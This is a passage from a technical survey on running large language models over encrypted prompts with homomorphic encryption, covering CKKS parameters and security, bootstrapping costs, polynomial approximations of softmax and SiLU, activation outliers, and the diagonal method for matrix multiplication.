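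Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation ...*, ran an 8-billion-parameter model with unencrypted weights on encrypted prompts, using a ring of degree 65,536. Their modulus is the product of 38 limbs, one of 60 bits and 37 of 59 bits, so it is 2,243 bits long and allows 37 multiplications in sequence. With their settings, the auxiliary part would add roughly 470 bits. The total of about 2,700 bits is far above the 1,747 that the guidelines allow for 128-bit security. For a given ring, security is roughly inversely proportional to the modulus's length in bits, which would put this setting at around 80 bits. Breaking 128-bit security would take about 280 trillion times as much work. Fan and colleagues do not give a security level when they describe the experiment.

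Doubling the ring dimension to 131,072 would bring the setting back within the limit, but every ciphertext would double in size and every operation would take more than twice as long. Keeping the ring dimension and shortening the chain would leave about 23 levels instead of 37. Bootstrapping uses around 15 levels, so the model would have about 8 left for inference instead of 22 and would need to bootstrap much more often.

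The 2024 guidelines assume that nobody can exploit the structure of the ring, an assumption that the quantum algorithm of November 2026 has put in doubt. They also leave out sparse keys, whose coefficients are mostly zero, although many implementations use them to make bootstrapping easier. Kanpak and Unat use a key with only 192 non-zero coefficients out of 65,536 and a modulus of 1,465 bits. The standard estimation software estimates that the fastest attack on it would take 2^140.8 operations. The security margin may be wider than designers believed for some sparse keys, because *TUTTI* (Köstler and Guimarães, 2026) found that earlier papers had underestimated the work required for one family of attacks by at least 25 bits.

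### What each level takes in memory and time

In a ring of degree 65,536, each limb of a ciphertext takes 1 MiB, because it consists of two polynomials, each with 65,536 coefficients of 8 bytes. A fresh ciphertext in Fan and colleagues' system therefore takes 38 MiB. Its 32,768 numbers would fit in 64 KiB unencrypted, at two bytes each. The server has to process every limb in every addition and multiplication, so a ciphertext with many levels left is also slower to work with. *EncFormer* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the division after each multiplication removes one limb, so ciphertexts shrink as the computation goes on.

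The evaluation keys grow faster than the ciphertexts. To convert a result to the original key, the server splits the ciphertext into groups of limbs, and the evaluation key contains one full-size ciphertext for each group. Kanpak and Unat use 28 limbs in groups of two, plus two auxiliary limbs. Each key holds 14 ciphertexts of 30 MiB, or 420 MiB, and the full set of keys takes 19.7 GiB. Larger groups would make the keys smaller and the conversion faster, but they need a larger auxiliary modulus, which leaves room for fewer levels.

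If the weights are encrypted too, every limb adds 32 bytes per weight. For 8 billion weights that is 256 GB per limb, compared with 16 GB for the unencrypted model at two bytes per weight. A weight needs at least two limbs to be multiplied, so the minimum is about 512 GB. Encrypting every weight with all 28 limbs that Kanpak and Unat use would take more than 7 TB. The stored weights never need bootstrapping, because multiplying by them leaves the stored copy unchanged.

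### How CKKS bootstrapping works

A ciphertext that has run out of levels has one limb left. Decrypting it means computing c₀ + c₁s and reducing the result modulo q, the size of that limb. Bootstrapping performs these operations under encryption.

The server begins by raising the modulus. Suppose q is 1,000, the key is 12 and the ciphertext is (264, 145). Then 264 + 145 × 12 = 2,004, which is 4 modulo 1,000, so the message is 4. The server then treats the same two numbers as a ciphertext modulo 1,000,000. This takes almost no work and gives the ciphertext room for multiplication again, but it now decrypts to 2,004, which is the message plus an unknown multiple of 1,000. The rest of the procedure removes that multiple.

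The unwanted multiples are in the coefficients of the encrypted polynomial, but CKKS computes on slots. Each slot holds the polynomial's value at a particular point, which depends on all the coefficients. The server therefore moves the coefficients into slots by multiplying by a fixed, unencrypted matrix, a kind of Fourier transform. There are twice as many coefficients as slots, so the result fills two ciphertexts.

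The next step is reduction modulo q. CKKS cannot compute remainders, so the server evaluates a polynomial that approximates a sine wave with period q, which nearly matches the remainder for small messages. With q = 1,000 and an input of 2,004, the function (1,000/2π) × sin(2πx/1,000) equals 3.9996, close to the correct 4. With an input of 2,100, it equals 93.5 instead of 100, so q must be much larger than the message.

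The polynomial has to cover every multiple of q that might occur, and sparse keys keep that range small. By default, Lattigo, an open-source FHE library, temporarily switches the ciphertext to a key with 32 non-zero coefficients, so the polynomial only has to cover multiples from −15 to 15. Lattigo uses a degree-30 polynomial on an eighth of that range, which takes five levels. It then applies cos 2x = 2cos²x − 1 three times, at one level each, to extend the result to the full range. Dense keys, whose coefficients are mostly non-zero, can require a range of about ±512 and more levels. A shared key that is the sum of several holders' sparse keys has more non-zero coefficients than any one of them, so it also needs a wider range.

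Finally, a second matrix multiplication moves the numbers from the slots back to the coefficients. The table shows how many levels the steps use in three settings with a ring of degree 65,536. The first setting comes from Lattigo's documentation on pkg.go.dev. The other two, one for Lattigo and one for the OpenFHE library, come from Bossuat and colleagues.

| | Lattigo, sparse keys | Lattigo, dense key | OpenFHE, dense key |
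|---|---|---|---|
| Raising the modulus | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coefficients to slots | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Reduction by polynomial | 8 | 12 | 13 |
| Slots to coefficients | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Levels left for the model | 9 | 10 | 6 |
| Precision afterwards | 26.6 bits | 15.9 bits | 12.0 bits |

In the first setting, bootstrapping uses 821 of the modulus's 1,241 bits (excluding the auxiliary part), leaving a third for running the model. Using one large matrix in the matrix steps, instead of several simpler ones in sequence, saves four levels but makes each bootstrap slower, according to the OpenFHE forum thread *OpenFHE CKKS chooses modulus chain that doesn't guarantee 128 bits of security*. Some newer implementations move the last step to the beginning, when the ciphertext has few limbs and the multiplication takes less time.

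### What happens to precision

Gentry's original bootstrapping removes noise, whereas CKKS bootstrapping restores the levels but keeps the existing error and adds more from the polynomial approximation and the operations. The 12.0 bits in the last column equal between three and four decimal digits. In *CKKS Bootstrapping*, another OpenFHE forum thread, a user reports that most of the precision loss comes with the first bootstrap, and that a statistical model kept four to five correct digits through hundreds of bootstraps.

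Neural networks usually tolerate such errors. Fan and colleagues measured an error of about 0.0001 at a typical bootstrap, while their model could tolerate errors of 0.003 to 0.02 in the functions they approximated. But a single bootstrap can have a much larger error than average. Kanpak and Unat traced a wrong output token in a small test model to one bootstrap whose error of 0.0056 was 32 times the error at the same point in a successful run. The next operation divided by a number that had shrunk to about the same size as the error.

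Limited precision is a bigger obstacle when the developer and the beneficiary decrypt jointly. The noise that protects the developer's key removes about 45 bits of precision from the answer, even at the lower of the two security levels in the previous section, so an answer accurate to 26.6 bits would be lost completely. Libraries can repeat the bootstrap to correct the remaining error, but each repetition takes time and uses more of the modulus. Published timings for encrypted-input inference do not include this work.

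### What a bootstrap costs

When Gentry and Shai Halevi first implemented bootstrapping in 2011, refreshing a single bit took between 30 seconds and 30 minutes, depending on the parameters. Later schemes packed many numbers into each ciphertext and took minutes to bootstrap about a thousand of them. Current CKKS implementations refresh thousands of numbers in milliseconds on a graphics processor (GPU).

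Köstler and Guimarães collected times for ordinary processors and added their own method, which spreads the work over many cores. Agulló-Domingo, Pascoe and colleagues did the same for GPUs (*High Throughput Meets Low Latency*, 2026). In the table below, the H100 and B200 are Nvidia data-centre GPUs, the RTX 5090 is a consumer model and the RTX PRO 6000 is a workstation model.

| Implementation | Hardware | Numbers refreshed | Time | Levels left | Time per number |
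|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional CKKS | 1 processor core | 32,768 | about 9 s | not given | 275 µs |
| Conventional CKKS | 32 processor cores | 32,768 | 1.09 s | not given | 33 µs |
| Köstler and Guimarães | 192 processor threads | 4,096 | 46 ms | 1 | 11 µs |
| Kanpak and Unat | one H100 | 16,384 | 368.4 ms | 13 | 22 µs |
| Cerium | one B200 | 32,768 if full | 14.5 ms | 18 | 0.44 µs |
| HEAAN | one RTX 5090 | 32,768 | 6.97 ms | not given | 0.21 µs |
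| Agulló-Domingo and colleagues | one RTX PRO 6000 | 16,384 | 4.82 ms | 1 | 0.29 µs |

The time per number is meaningful only if the slots are full. In *Low-Latency Bootstrapping for CKKS using Roots of Unity* (2026), a conventional OpenFHE bootstrap on a laptop processor took 1.7 seconds for one number and 3.6 seconds for 1,024. The larger batch reduced the time per number to 3.5 milliseconds, but the user waited about twice as long.

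The fastest bootstrap, from Agulló-Domingo and colleagues, may not be the best one for a language model. It leaves one level and about 7 bits of precision, so the server would have to bootstrap again after a single multiplication. Cerium's bootstrap takes three times as long but leaves 18 levels and about 20 bits. It therefore takes about one-twelfth as much time per slot per level, partly because Cerium uses a more powerful GPU.

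Kanpak and Unat's bootstrap takes 25 times as long as Cerium's in a ring of the same degree. Cerium ran on a B200, which is newer than the H100 Kanpak and Unat used, and it combines many small GPU operations into fewer large ones. Kanpak and Unat add that Cerium's figure comes from a standalone benchmark, whereas they timed theirs inside a program that generates text. HEAAN is closed-source, and its developer has not published how it reaches 6.97 milliseconds. Papers also differ in key sparsity and security level. To make such results comparable, Al Badawi and colleagues propose a standard reporting card for encrypted language models.

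All these times are for ciphertexts under a single key. With separate keys for the weights and the prompt, bootstrapping would take longer, because it uses many of the multiplications that Chen and colleagues found to be three times slower. A shared key avoids this slowdown, though bootstrapping may still take longer if the polynomial has to cover a wider range.

### Lookup tables in TFHE

TFHE can apply a lookup table to an encrypted number while refreshing it, which Zama's *security and cryptography* documentation calls programmable bootstrapping. For ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, the table for inputs from −4 to 3 is 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3. The server writes these outputs along the coefficients of a polynomial and uses an encrypted copy of the key to rotate the polynomial by the hidden input. This moves the correct output to the first position, inside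 a fresh ciphertext, and the server never learns its value.

The result is exact, apart from a tiny chance of failure, but each bootstrap handles only one number and takes longer with a larger table. On an H100, Zama's TFHE-rs library takes 0.80 milliseconds to bootstrap one bit, 0.97 for a 4-bit number and 9.9 for a 6-bit number. A feed-forward network in Llama 3 8B has 14,336 intermediate values per token, so applying a 4-bit table to them one after another would take about 14 seconds for a single layer.

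Processing many TFHE ciphertexts in parallel increases throughput, but it remains well below that of CKKS. According to Agulló-Domingo and colleagues, the best TFHE-type implementation that does this refreshes 40,166 bits per second on an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU. Their version of CKKS bootstrapping, which also evaluates lookup tables, refreshes 3.13 million bits per second on the same GPU. With 6-bit tables, it processes 32,768 numbers in 31.4 milliseconds, while TFHE-rs takes 15.7 milliseconds for one number.

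A CKKS bootstrap can apply a smooth function to real numbers while refreshing them. Refreshing 16,384 numbers and applying GELU took 5.55 milliseconds, only 15% longer than refreshing them alone. The results have about 7 bits of precision and one level left. In a ring of degree 131,072, the same approach reaches 28.5 bits with 23 levels left.

TFHE was long the obvious choice for computing one answer quickly, but its advantage is shrinking. Köstler and Guimarães refresh a single CKKS number in 4.6 milliseconds on 32 processor threads, compared with 7.3 milliseconds for a 4-bit number in TFHE-rs. But their bootstrap does not apply a lookup table, and its result is approximate, with 6.5 bits of precision. For a single number on a B200, TFHE-rs is still faster than the method of Agulló-Domingo and colleagues. In language models, TFHE is probably best used for a few difficult functions inside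 a program that otherwise runs in CKKS. Kanpak and Unat mention one such hybrid, ROSETTA, which estimates how much computation each nonlinear operation would take under both schemes and assigns it to one of them.

### Where to place the bootstraps

The simplest policy is to bootstrap a ciphertext when it has no levels left, but this can waste bootstraps. In attention, for example, the query and the key come from the same vector. Suppose that each multiplication uses one level, that a bootstrap leaves three, and that every ciphertext is full:

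| Operation | Levels left if the server waits | Levels left if it bootstraps early |
|---|---|---|
| Start with the input | 2 | 2 |
| Multiply it by a readable scale | 1 | 1 |
| Bootstrap the scaled input | | 3 |
| Multiply by the query weights | 0 | 2 |
| Multiply by the key weights | 0 | 2 |
| Bootstrap the query and the key | 3 each | |
| Multiply the query by the key | 2 | 1 |
| Total bootstraps | 2 | 1 |

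Bootstrapping before the paths split saves one bootstrap, but the two weight multiplications then process four limbs instead of two, which takes about twice as long, and the result has one level fewer. This is worthwhile if bootstraps take up most of the running time, as they do for Kanpak and Unat. It is less clear for Fan and colleagues, who spent 2.30 seconds of an 11.12-second layer on bootstrapping and 5.65 on matrix multiplication. Encrypted weights would make matrix multiplication even slower, which is a reason to multiply when few limbs are left.

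Kanpak and Unat place bootstraps by a manual rule. They divide the model into stages and count the levels that each stage uses. The server bootstraps a ciphertext before a stage if it has fewer levels left than the stage needs. In the example, if the query, key and score calculations form one stage, that stage needs two levels but the scaled input has only one. The server therefore bootstraps the input first, which is the better placement. The levels do not depend on the encrypted values, so the server can work out the whole schedule before it receives a prompt.

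Reducing the number of ciphertexts that need refreshing can help more than rescheduling the bootstraps. Kanpak and Unat skip ciphertexts that cannot affect the answer and pack sparsely filled ones together before bootstrapping. These changes made a short test run with GPT-2 small 4.2 times as fast.

Compilers can also search for a placement automatically. *Towards Efficient Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2025) notes that finding the best one is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case quickly. The compilers therefore simplify the problem in different ways:

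- DaCapo picks out promising points by tracking which ciphertexts the program still needs, then compares the estimated running times of different combinations. Its developers reported an average speedup of 1.21 times over programs with bootstraps placed by hand.
- Orion treats the choice as a search for the shortest path through a graph of the network.
- ReSBM divides the program into regions and plans bootstraps together with the divisions that follow multiplications. It restores only as many levels as the next operations need, because extra limbs slow them down.
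- Orbit writes the placement as a set of linear equations and inequalities with whole-number unknowns and passes it to a standard solver.
- HALO places bootstraps inside loops without first writing out every repetition.

These simplifications can exclude good placements. *Cachemir* (2026), which describes a system for generating text from encrypted prompts, criticizes DaCapo for its slow search and Orion for placing bootstraps only between layers. It adapts Orion's method to remove that restriction. An earlier compiler, Fhelipe, ignores the connections that add a layer's input back to its output, and transformers have two of these in every layer. Text generation is also a problem because the computation grows with each new token. HALO requires every iteration of a loop to use the same levels, and the other four compilers need a program of fixed size.

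If the model's weights are to be encrypted, the schedule has to be ready before the developer encrypts them. The server can discard levels from a stored weight with almost no computation, but it can add levels only by bootstrapping. If a later schedule uses a weight matrix at a higher level than planned, the developer has to encrypt that matrix again or the server has to bootstrap every ciphertext in it.

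## Replacing nonlinear functions with polynomials

Softmax, the activation function and normalization use up many of the levels that bootstrapping restores. CKKS can compute only polynomials, so the server has to replace each of these functions with polynomials that approximate it over its likely inputs. The Llama models that recent systems run use SiLU, which is similar to GELU and equals x/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root mean square without subtracting the average. The server therefore has to approximate eˣ, 1/x, 1/√x and SiLU.

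The same problem arises with encrypted weights, but all the language-model systems in this section encrypt the input and leave the original model's weights readable to the server.

### Finding the best polynomial

The minimax polynomial of degree d is the one whose largest error on a chosen interval is as small as possible. Its error reaches that maximum at d + 2 or more points, alternately above and below the function. The Remez algorithm, which Fan and colleagues use, searches for those points. For SiLU between −2 and 2, with a polynomial of degree 2, it goes like this:

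1. Guess four points, say −2, −1, 0 and 1.
2. Find the polynomial whose errors at those points are equal in size and alternate in sign. This means solving four linear equations for three coefficients and the size of the error. The answer is 0.0203 + 0.5x + 0.1904x², with an error of 0.0203 at each point.
3. Look for the largest error anywhere in the interval. It is 0.0297, near x = −1.36 and x = 1.36.
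4. Move the two inner guesses there and solve again. The new polynomial is 0.0250 + 0.5x + 0.1904x². Its error is about 0.025 at all four points and no larger anywhere else, so the search is over.

The algorithm requires the degree in advance. Fan and colleagues raise the degree step by step until the largest error falls below their limit.

Quadratics fit much worse on a wider interval. Between −8 and 8, the best one is 0.469 + 0.5x + 0.0625x², and its maximum error is 0.47, nearly 19 times the error on the narrower interval. At x = 0, it gives 0.47, while SiLU gives 0. The next table shows the lowest degrees that keep the error for SiLU within 0.03 and within 2⁻¹² (about 0.00024), known in the field as 12-bit precision.

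| Interval | Degree for 0.03 | Levels | Degree for 2⁻¹² | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| −8 to 8 | 10 | 4 | 22 | 5 |
| −32 to 32 | 36 | 6 | 86 | 7 |

For a smooth function such as SiLU, the required polynomial degree grows roughly in proportion to the width of the interval, and each extra bit of precision adds a roughly constant amount. For functions with a sharp corner, the degree grows much faster with precision. Cho, Hanrot and colleagues note in *Fast and Accurate Homomorphic Softmax Evaluation* (2024) that for ReLU it doubles with every extra bit.

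The number of levels a polynomial needs grows much more slowly than its degree. Squaring x gives x², squaring again gives x⁴, and k squarings give x to the power 2ᵏ. A polynomial of degree d therefore needs only log₂(d + 1) levels, rounded up. The number of multiplications between ciphertexts grows with the square root of d. Making the interval four times as wide adds about two levels and roughly doubles the number of these multiplications.

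### Softmax by repeated doubling

Softmax is harder because it divides by a sum that can vary by many orders of magnitude. With 128 scores between −32 and 0, the sum of the exponentials lies between about 10⁻¹² and 128, and no polynomial of reasonable degree approximates 1/x over that range. Ordinary software avoids this by first subtracting the largest score. Under encryption, finding the largest score requires comparisons, which themselves need deep polynomials.

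Cho and colleagues instead subtract a fixed upper bound c from every score. This leaves softmax unchanged, because it multiplies every exponential by e⁻ᶜ, which cancels when softmax divides each exponential by their sum. They then divide the scores by 2ᵏ, so the approximate exponential only has to be accurate on a short interval, and undo this scaling by doubling the scores k times.

The doubling works as follows. Let y = softmax(x), so that yᵢ = e^(xᵢ)/S, where S is the sum of the exponentials. Doubling a score squares its exponential, and e^(2xᵢ) = S²yᵢ². The factor S² appears above and below the line when these are divided by their sum, so it cancels:

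softmax(2x)ᵢ = yᵢ² / (y₁² + y₂² + … + yₙ²)

Take the scores 5, 3 and 1, with an upper bound of 5. Subtracting the bound gives 0, −2 and −4. With k = 2, the server divides by 4 to get 0, −0.5 and −1, and then runs two rounds:

| Step | First score | Second score | Third score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.000 | 0.607 | 0.368 |
| Round 1: multiply by 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.495 | 0.300 |
| Round 1: square | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
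| Round 2: multiply by 1.400 | 0.931 | 0.343 | 0.126 |
| Round 2: square | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |

The last row is the softmax of 5, 3 and 1. Each multiplier (0.816 and 1.400) is 1 divided by the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in the row before. Multiplying before squaring keeps the numbers from becoming so small that CKKS loses their digits.

The method replaces one very hard division with k easier ones. After the first round, the n shares add up to 1, so the sum of their squares lies between 1/n and 1, or between 1/128 and 1 for 128 scores. In the example with scores down to −32, three rounds are enough, and even the first sum lies between 0.04 and 128. Only the last multiplier has to be accurate, because an error in an earlier one scales all the scores by the same factor and cancels in the next round.

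Computing the multipliers uses most of the depth, but each softmax needs only one multiplier per round. In Cho and colleagues' experiments with 128 scores, the multipliers used 6k + 5 levels and the computation on the scores themselves used 2k + 4. The server can gather the sums from many softmaxes into a few ciphertexts and bootstrap only those. The method ran 2.5 to 8 times as fast as HETAL, an earlier system that finds the maximum, and was accurate to about 16 bits in the worst case.

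Fan and colleagues use this method with k = 2 in most of the 32 layers of Llama 3 8B, but they need k = 4 in the first two layers and k = 5 in the last, where the scores are more spread out.

### Outliers

A few activations in a large language model are hundreds of times as large as the rest. This hardly matters in unencrypted inference, but under CKKS the server applies the same polynomial to every slot of a ciphertext and cannot see which slot holds an outlier. A single outlier therefore means the polynomial must be accurate over a wide interval, which requires a high degree. Outliers also make bootstrapping less precise, because its inputs must first be scaled down to between −1 and 1.

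*Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) ran Llama-2-7B under CKKS and dealt with outliers in two ways that don't require retraining.

The first concerns certain special tokens, which produce values above 1,000 when they first appear in the input. Park and colleagues put a few such tokens in front of every prompt, so that the large values occur there and the user's own tokens produce smaller ones. Because these extra tokens are the same for every user, the server can process them once, unencrypted, and keep their attention keys and values in the key-value cache, which stores results for earlier tokens. With this prefix, the largest input to RMSNorm fell from 2,244 to 7.65 and the largest input to SiLU from 23.0 to 10.8. The largest input to softmax fell less, from 39.2 to 32.8.

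The second remedy is for vector positions that hold large values for almost every token. Multiplying a vector by a rotation matrix (unrelated to the slot rotations of CKKS) spreads a large value over all the positions without changing the vector's length. One such matrix turns (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4). With 4,096 positions, a single value of 64 becomes 1 or −1 in each. The next weight matrix has to include the inverse rotation to keep the model's output unchanged, since (xR)(R⁻¹W) = xW. Park and colleagues merge the rotations into the weights beforehand wherever the algebra allows, and the merged rotations add no encrypted computation.

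The two remedies work on different outliers, as the largest outputs of three weight matrices in each layer show:

| Weight matrix | Original | With prefix | With rotation | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second feed-forward matrix | 310.56 | 12.14 | 14.86 | 1.92 |
| Matrix that mixes the attention heads | 10.12 | 9.91 | 1.14 | 1.08 |
| Matrix that produces the values | 5.89 | 5.88 | 4.60 | 4.74 |

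With ranges this well controlled, Park and colleagues needed only k = 2 for softmax and a polynomial of degree 15 for the exponential, so the computation on the scores took 8 levels. The small k required polynomials of degree 128 for the multipliers. For SiLU, they used different polynomials in different slots, so that only the few positions that needed an interval of −24 to 24 used it, while the others used −16 to 16.

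A developer could apply both remedies before encrypting the weights, but would also have to encrypt the prefix's cached keys and values, because they are computed from the weights. The polynomials' coefficients, which the server would normally hold unencrypted, leak less, but they still reveal how large the numbers in each layer tend to get. Encrypting them too would require more multiplications between two ciphertexts, which are slower.

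### How much error a model can tolerate

Researchers usually judge approximations by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text (lower is better). It is the geometric mean of the inverse probabilities the model gives to each correct next token in the text. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8.

Park and colleagues simulated CKKS errors in unencrypted models to see how much precision they needed. At 12 bits, perplexity was the same as without the errors, 5.49 for Llama-2-7B and 6.13 for Llama-3-8B. At 9 bits, it rose only to 5.51 for Llama-2-7B but to 6.33 for Llama-3-8B. They chose 12 bits throughout.

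Fan and colleagues suspected that this was stricter than necessary for some functions. In building their system, Themis, they added random errors to the outputs of the exact functions in all 32 layers of Llama 3 8B and looked for the largest errors that raised perplexity by no more than 0.001. When all the functions shared one limit, it came out at 0.00226, about nine times the 12-bit limit. They then raised the limits one function at a time, starting with SiLU, and kept the errors in the other functions switched on. Finally they ran the Remez algorithm with the new limits:

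| Function | New limit | Total degree at 12 bits | Total degree at the new limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√x in RMSNorm before attention | 0.0099 | 8,032 | 7,962 |
| 1/√x in RMSNorm before the feed-forward network | 0.0099 | 6,848 | 6,741 |
| SiLU | 0.0199 | 2,048 | 736 |
| Exponential in softmax | 0.0031 | 544 | 279 |
| 1/√x in softmax | unchanged | 6,976 | 6,976 |
| All functions, 32 layers | | 24,448 | 22,694 |

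The total fell by only 7%, but the fall in SiLU's degree from 2,048 to 736 matters more than its share suggests, because SiLU processes 14,336 numbers per token in every layer, while RMSNorm needs one inverse square root per token. The levels used by SiLU, added up over the layers, fell from 199 to 155, so the ciphertexts that enter the next matrix multiplication can be smaller. The time for a whole feed-forward network still fell only from 4.30 to 3.98 seconds, because matrix multiplication takes up most of that time.

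With exact functions, the model's perplexity was 12.67 on 1,016 tokens of Wikipedia text. With polynomials it was 12.79, both at 12 bits and at the relaxed limits. Relaxing the limits did no measurable harm, though 1,016 tokens is a small sample. Switching to polynomials raised perplexity by 0.12, about 120 times the increase of 0.001 that the search had allowed. The search may have underestimated the increase because random errors partly average out, whereas a polynomial makes the same error every time it gets the same input. Fan and colleagues warn that the search cannot replace a test of the final polynomials.

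These tests were all run without encryption, so they leave out the errors that CKKS adds. Fan and colleagues' paper has a row for perplexity under encryption, but it contains only the placeholder "XXX". A newer version may include the result. They report that three encrypted runs on a 128-token prompt all produced the expected next token.

### When an input leaves the interval

Designers set the intervals by running sample texts through the unencrypted model and recording the largest and smallest inputs to each function. Fan and colleagues widen the recorded range by a factor of 1.2. They found that the typical range was about the same in two collections of English text, WikiText-2 and C4, although it differed in some layers. This is weak evidence that the intervals will suit prompts that are in another language or consist mostly of computer code.

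The error of a high-degree polynomial approximation grows very quickly outside its interval. The degree-22 polynomial for SiLU between −8 and 8 is never off by more than 0.0002 inside the interval, but it is off by about 2 at 8.8, about 126 at 9.6, and about 700 million at 16. The next layers feed these numbers into more polynomials. A number too large for the ciphertext's modulus wraps around, which can ruin the other slots as well, because every coefficient of the encrypted polynomial depends on all the slots. The server can't detect any of this, and the ciphertext it returns looks normal.

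Kern, Manino and colleagues measured how often this happens in small image classifiers in *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026). They set the intervals for one network using handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, then tested it on digits from another collection, USPS. Of the unmodified USPS images, 5.18% pushed some value out of its interval. Slightly rotating and shifting the images and adding noise raised this to 12.3%. A larger network for colour photographs had no failures on new photographs, but small changes designed to cause failures made it fail on 46.7% of them. When they ran some of the failing digits under CKKS, every one produced an arithmetic error.

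Kern and colleagues fix this by calculating intervals that no permitted input can leave, using software that proves limits on the values a network can compute. This eliminated the failures. Accuracy stayed at 97.80% for the digits and fell from 77.28% to 75.13% for the larger photograph network. They demonstrated the method only on networks with a few layers. For a transformer with billions of weights, the provable limits might be so wide that they require polynomials of impractically high degree.

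Such failures would make a promised model unreliable, and neither side could easily diagnose them. The beneficiary would decrypt nonsense without knowing whether the prompt, the host or the model was at fault. Resending the prompt would not help, because the same values would leave the same intervals. It would also show the host that decryption had failed, and the key-recovery attack by Bian and colleagues exploits this kind of reaction.

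### Changing the model instead

The alternative is to replace the difficult functions with easier ones and retrain the model to use them. In *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2024) replaced softmax with a Gaussian kernel, which scores a query q and a key k by how close they are, as exp(−‖q − k‖²/(2√n)), where n is the length of the vectors. The score never exceeds 1 and they don't divide it by a total, so they avoid both the maximum and the division in softmax. Encrypted inference on a two-layer version of the language model BERT became 2.3 times as fast, and they describe its accuracy as comparable to the unencrypted model's. *Felid* (2026), a design for fine-tuning models on encrypted data, uses either the same kernel or one that ignores keys beyond a certain distance.

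Park, Lee and Lee, in *Powerformer*, replaced softmax with a function based on ReLU. Their approach worked well on BERT but less well on newer models. Park, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Softmax Reformulation for Homomorphic Encryption via Moment Generating Function*, tested Powerformer's BPMax function, which divides by a fixed number instead of the actual sum, after retraining each model to imitate its original version:

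| Model | Task | Accuracy with softmax | Accuracy with BPMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Positive or negative film review | 93.11% | 87.15% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Sorting requests into 150 categories | 86.67% | 81.40% |
| ViT-Base (an image model) | Sorting images into 1,000 categories | 85.10% | 76.88% |

The same paper proposes a compromise, MGF-softmax, which estimates the sum from the average μ and the variance σ² of the n scores. If the scores follow a bell curve, each share is close to exp(xᵢ − μ − σ²/2 − ln n), so no division is needed. For the scores 2, 1 and 0, this gives 0.65, 0.24 and 0.09, close to the true 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. For 5, 3 and 1, it gives 0.65, 0.09 and 0.01 instead of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. The estimate improves with more scores, provided they follow a bell curve.

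After retraining, models with MGF-softmax came within one percentage point of their original accuracy and used 7 to 10 levels for each softmax. BPMax used 2, and Cho and colleagues' method used up to 41 on the Llama model and 52 on the image models. The comparison is somewhat unfavourable to the doubling method, which can use far fewer levels when the scores stay in a narrow range, as the fixed settings in the Llama-2-7B system show. The tests also cover only classification, so they don't show whether the models became worse at writing.

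*PowerSoftmax* also warns that models with simpler attention may be hard to train at larger sizes, and it offers a variant designed to keep training stable. Keller and Sun (2026), in *On MPC-friendly Softmax*, studied a softmax substitute meant for joint computation by several parties, which has similar difficulties with exponentials and division. They concluded that the substitute was of limited use and that designers should keep the original softmax.

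Retraining a promised model also means that the beneficiary would receive a different model from the one it was promised, and only the developer could tell how different. Al Badawi and colleagues call a system "model-preserving" if it runs a standard model without retraining or substituted functions and encrypts the whole prompt. Such a system avoids this problem, but only 20% of the implementations they surveyed qualify. The Llama-2-7B system needs no retraining, but it does not qualify because it leaves most of a long prompt unencrypted.

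So far, the evidence suggests that model-preserving conversion loses little accuracy. Al Badawi and colleagues found that task accuracy stayed high from BERT-Tiny, with about 4 million weights, to Llama-3-8B, and the perplexity of 12.79 in Fan and colleagues' test is also encouraging. *ELLMo* (Guzelhan, Daksha and colleagues, 2026) tested BERT-Tiny under actual encryption and lost between 0 and 1.5% accuracy. It replaced the exact maximum in softmax with a statistical estimate and avoided some of the divisions in normalization, which reduced bootstrapping by up to 46%.

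## Multiplying encrypted data by large weight matrices

Matrix multiplication takes most of the running time in a large model. One layer of Llama 3 8B has seven weight matrices with about 218 million weights, and the server multiplies every token's vector by all of them. Four of the matrices belong to attention. The other three, called gate, up and down, make up the feed-forward network. The server applies SiLU to the gate matrix's output, multiplies the result elementwise by the up matrix's output, and then multiplies by the down matrix. All the systems in this section encrypt only the user's input and leave the weights unencrypted.

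### The diagonal method

The background section describes how to compute one sum of products by multiplying slot by slot, then rotating and adding. Repeating this for each row of a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns would take about 49,000 rotations and leave the results in 4,096 different ciphertexts. The diagonal method avoids this by splitting the matrix into diagonals instead of rows.

Take a matrix with the rows (2, 1, 0, 3), (1, 0, 2, 1), (0, 3, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 0, 4), and an encrypted vector (1, 2, 3, 4). The main diagonal is (2, 0, 1, 4). The next one starts one place further right and wraps around at the edge, which gives (1, 2, 1, 1). The server multiplies each diagonal by a rotated copy of the vector and adds up the products:

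| Vector rotated by | Rotated vector | Diagonal | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2, 3, 4) | (2, 0, 1, 4) | (2, 0, 3, 16) |
| 1 | (2, 3, 4, 1) | (1, 2, 1, 1) | (2, 6, 4, 1) |
| 2 | (3, 4, 1, 2) | (0, 1, 0, 2) | (0, 4, 0, 4) |
| 3 | (4, 1, 2, 3) | (3, 1, 3, 0) | (12, 1, 6, 0) |
| Sum | | | (16, 11, 13, 21) |

The sum is the product of the matrix and the vector. Its first entry is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 0 × 3 + 3 × 4 = 16. The computation took three rotations and one level, and the result is in a single ciphertext, in the same order as the input. In general, a d × d matrix needs d − 1 rotations.

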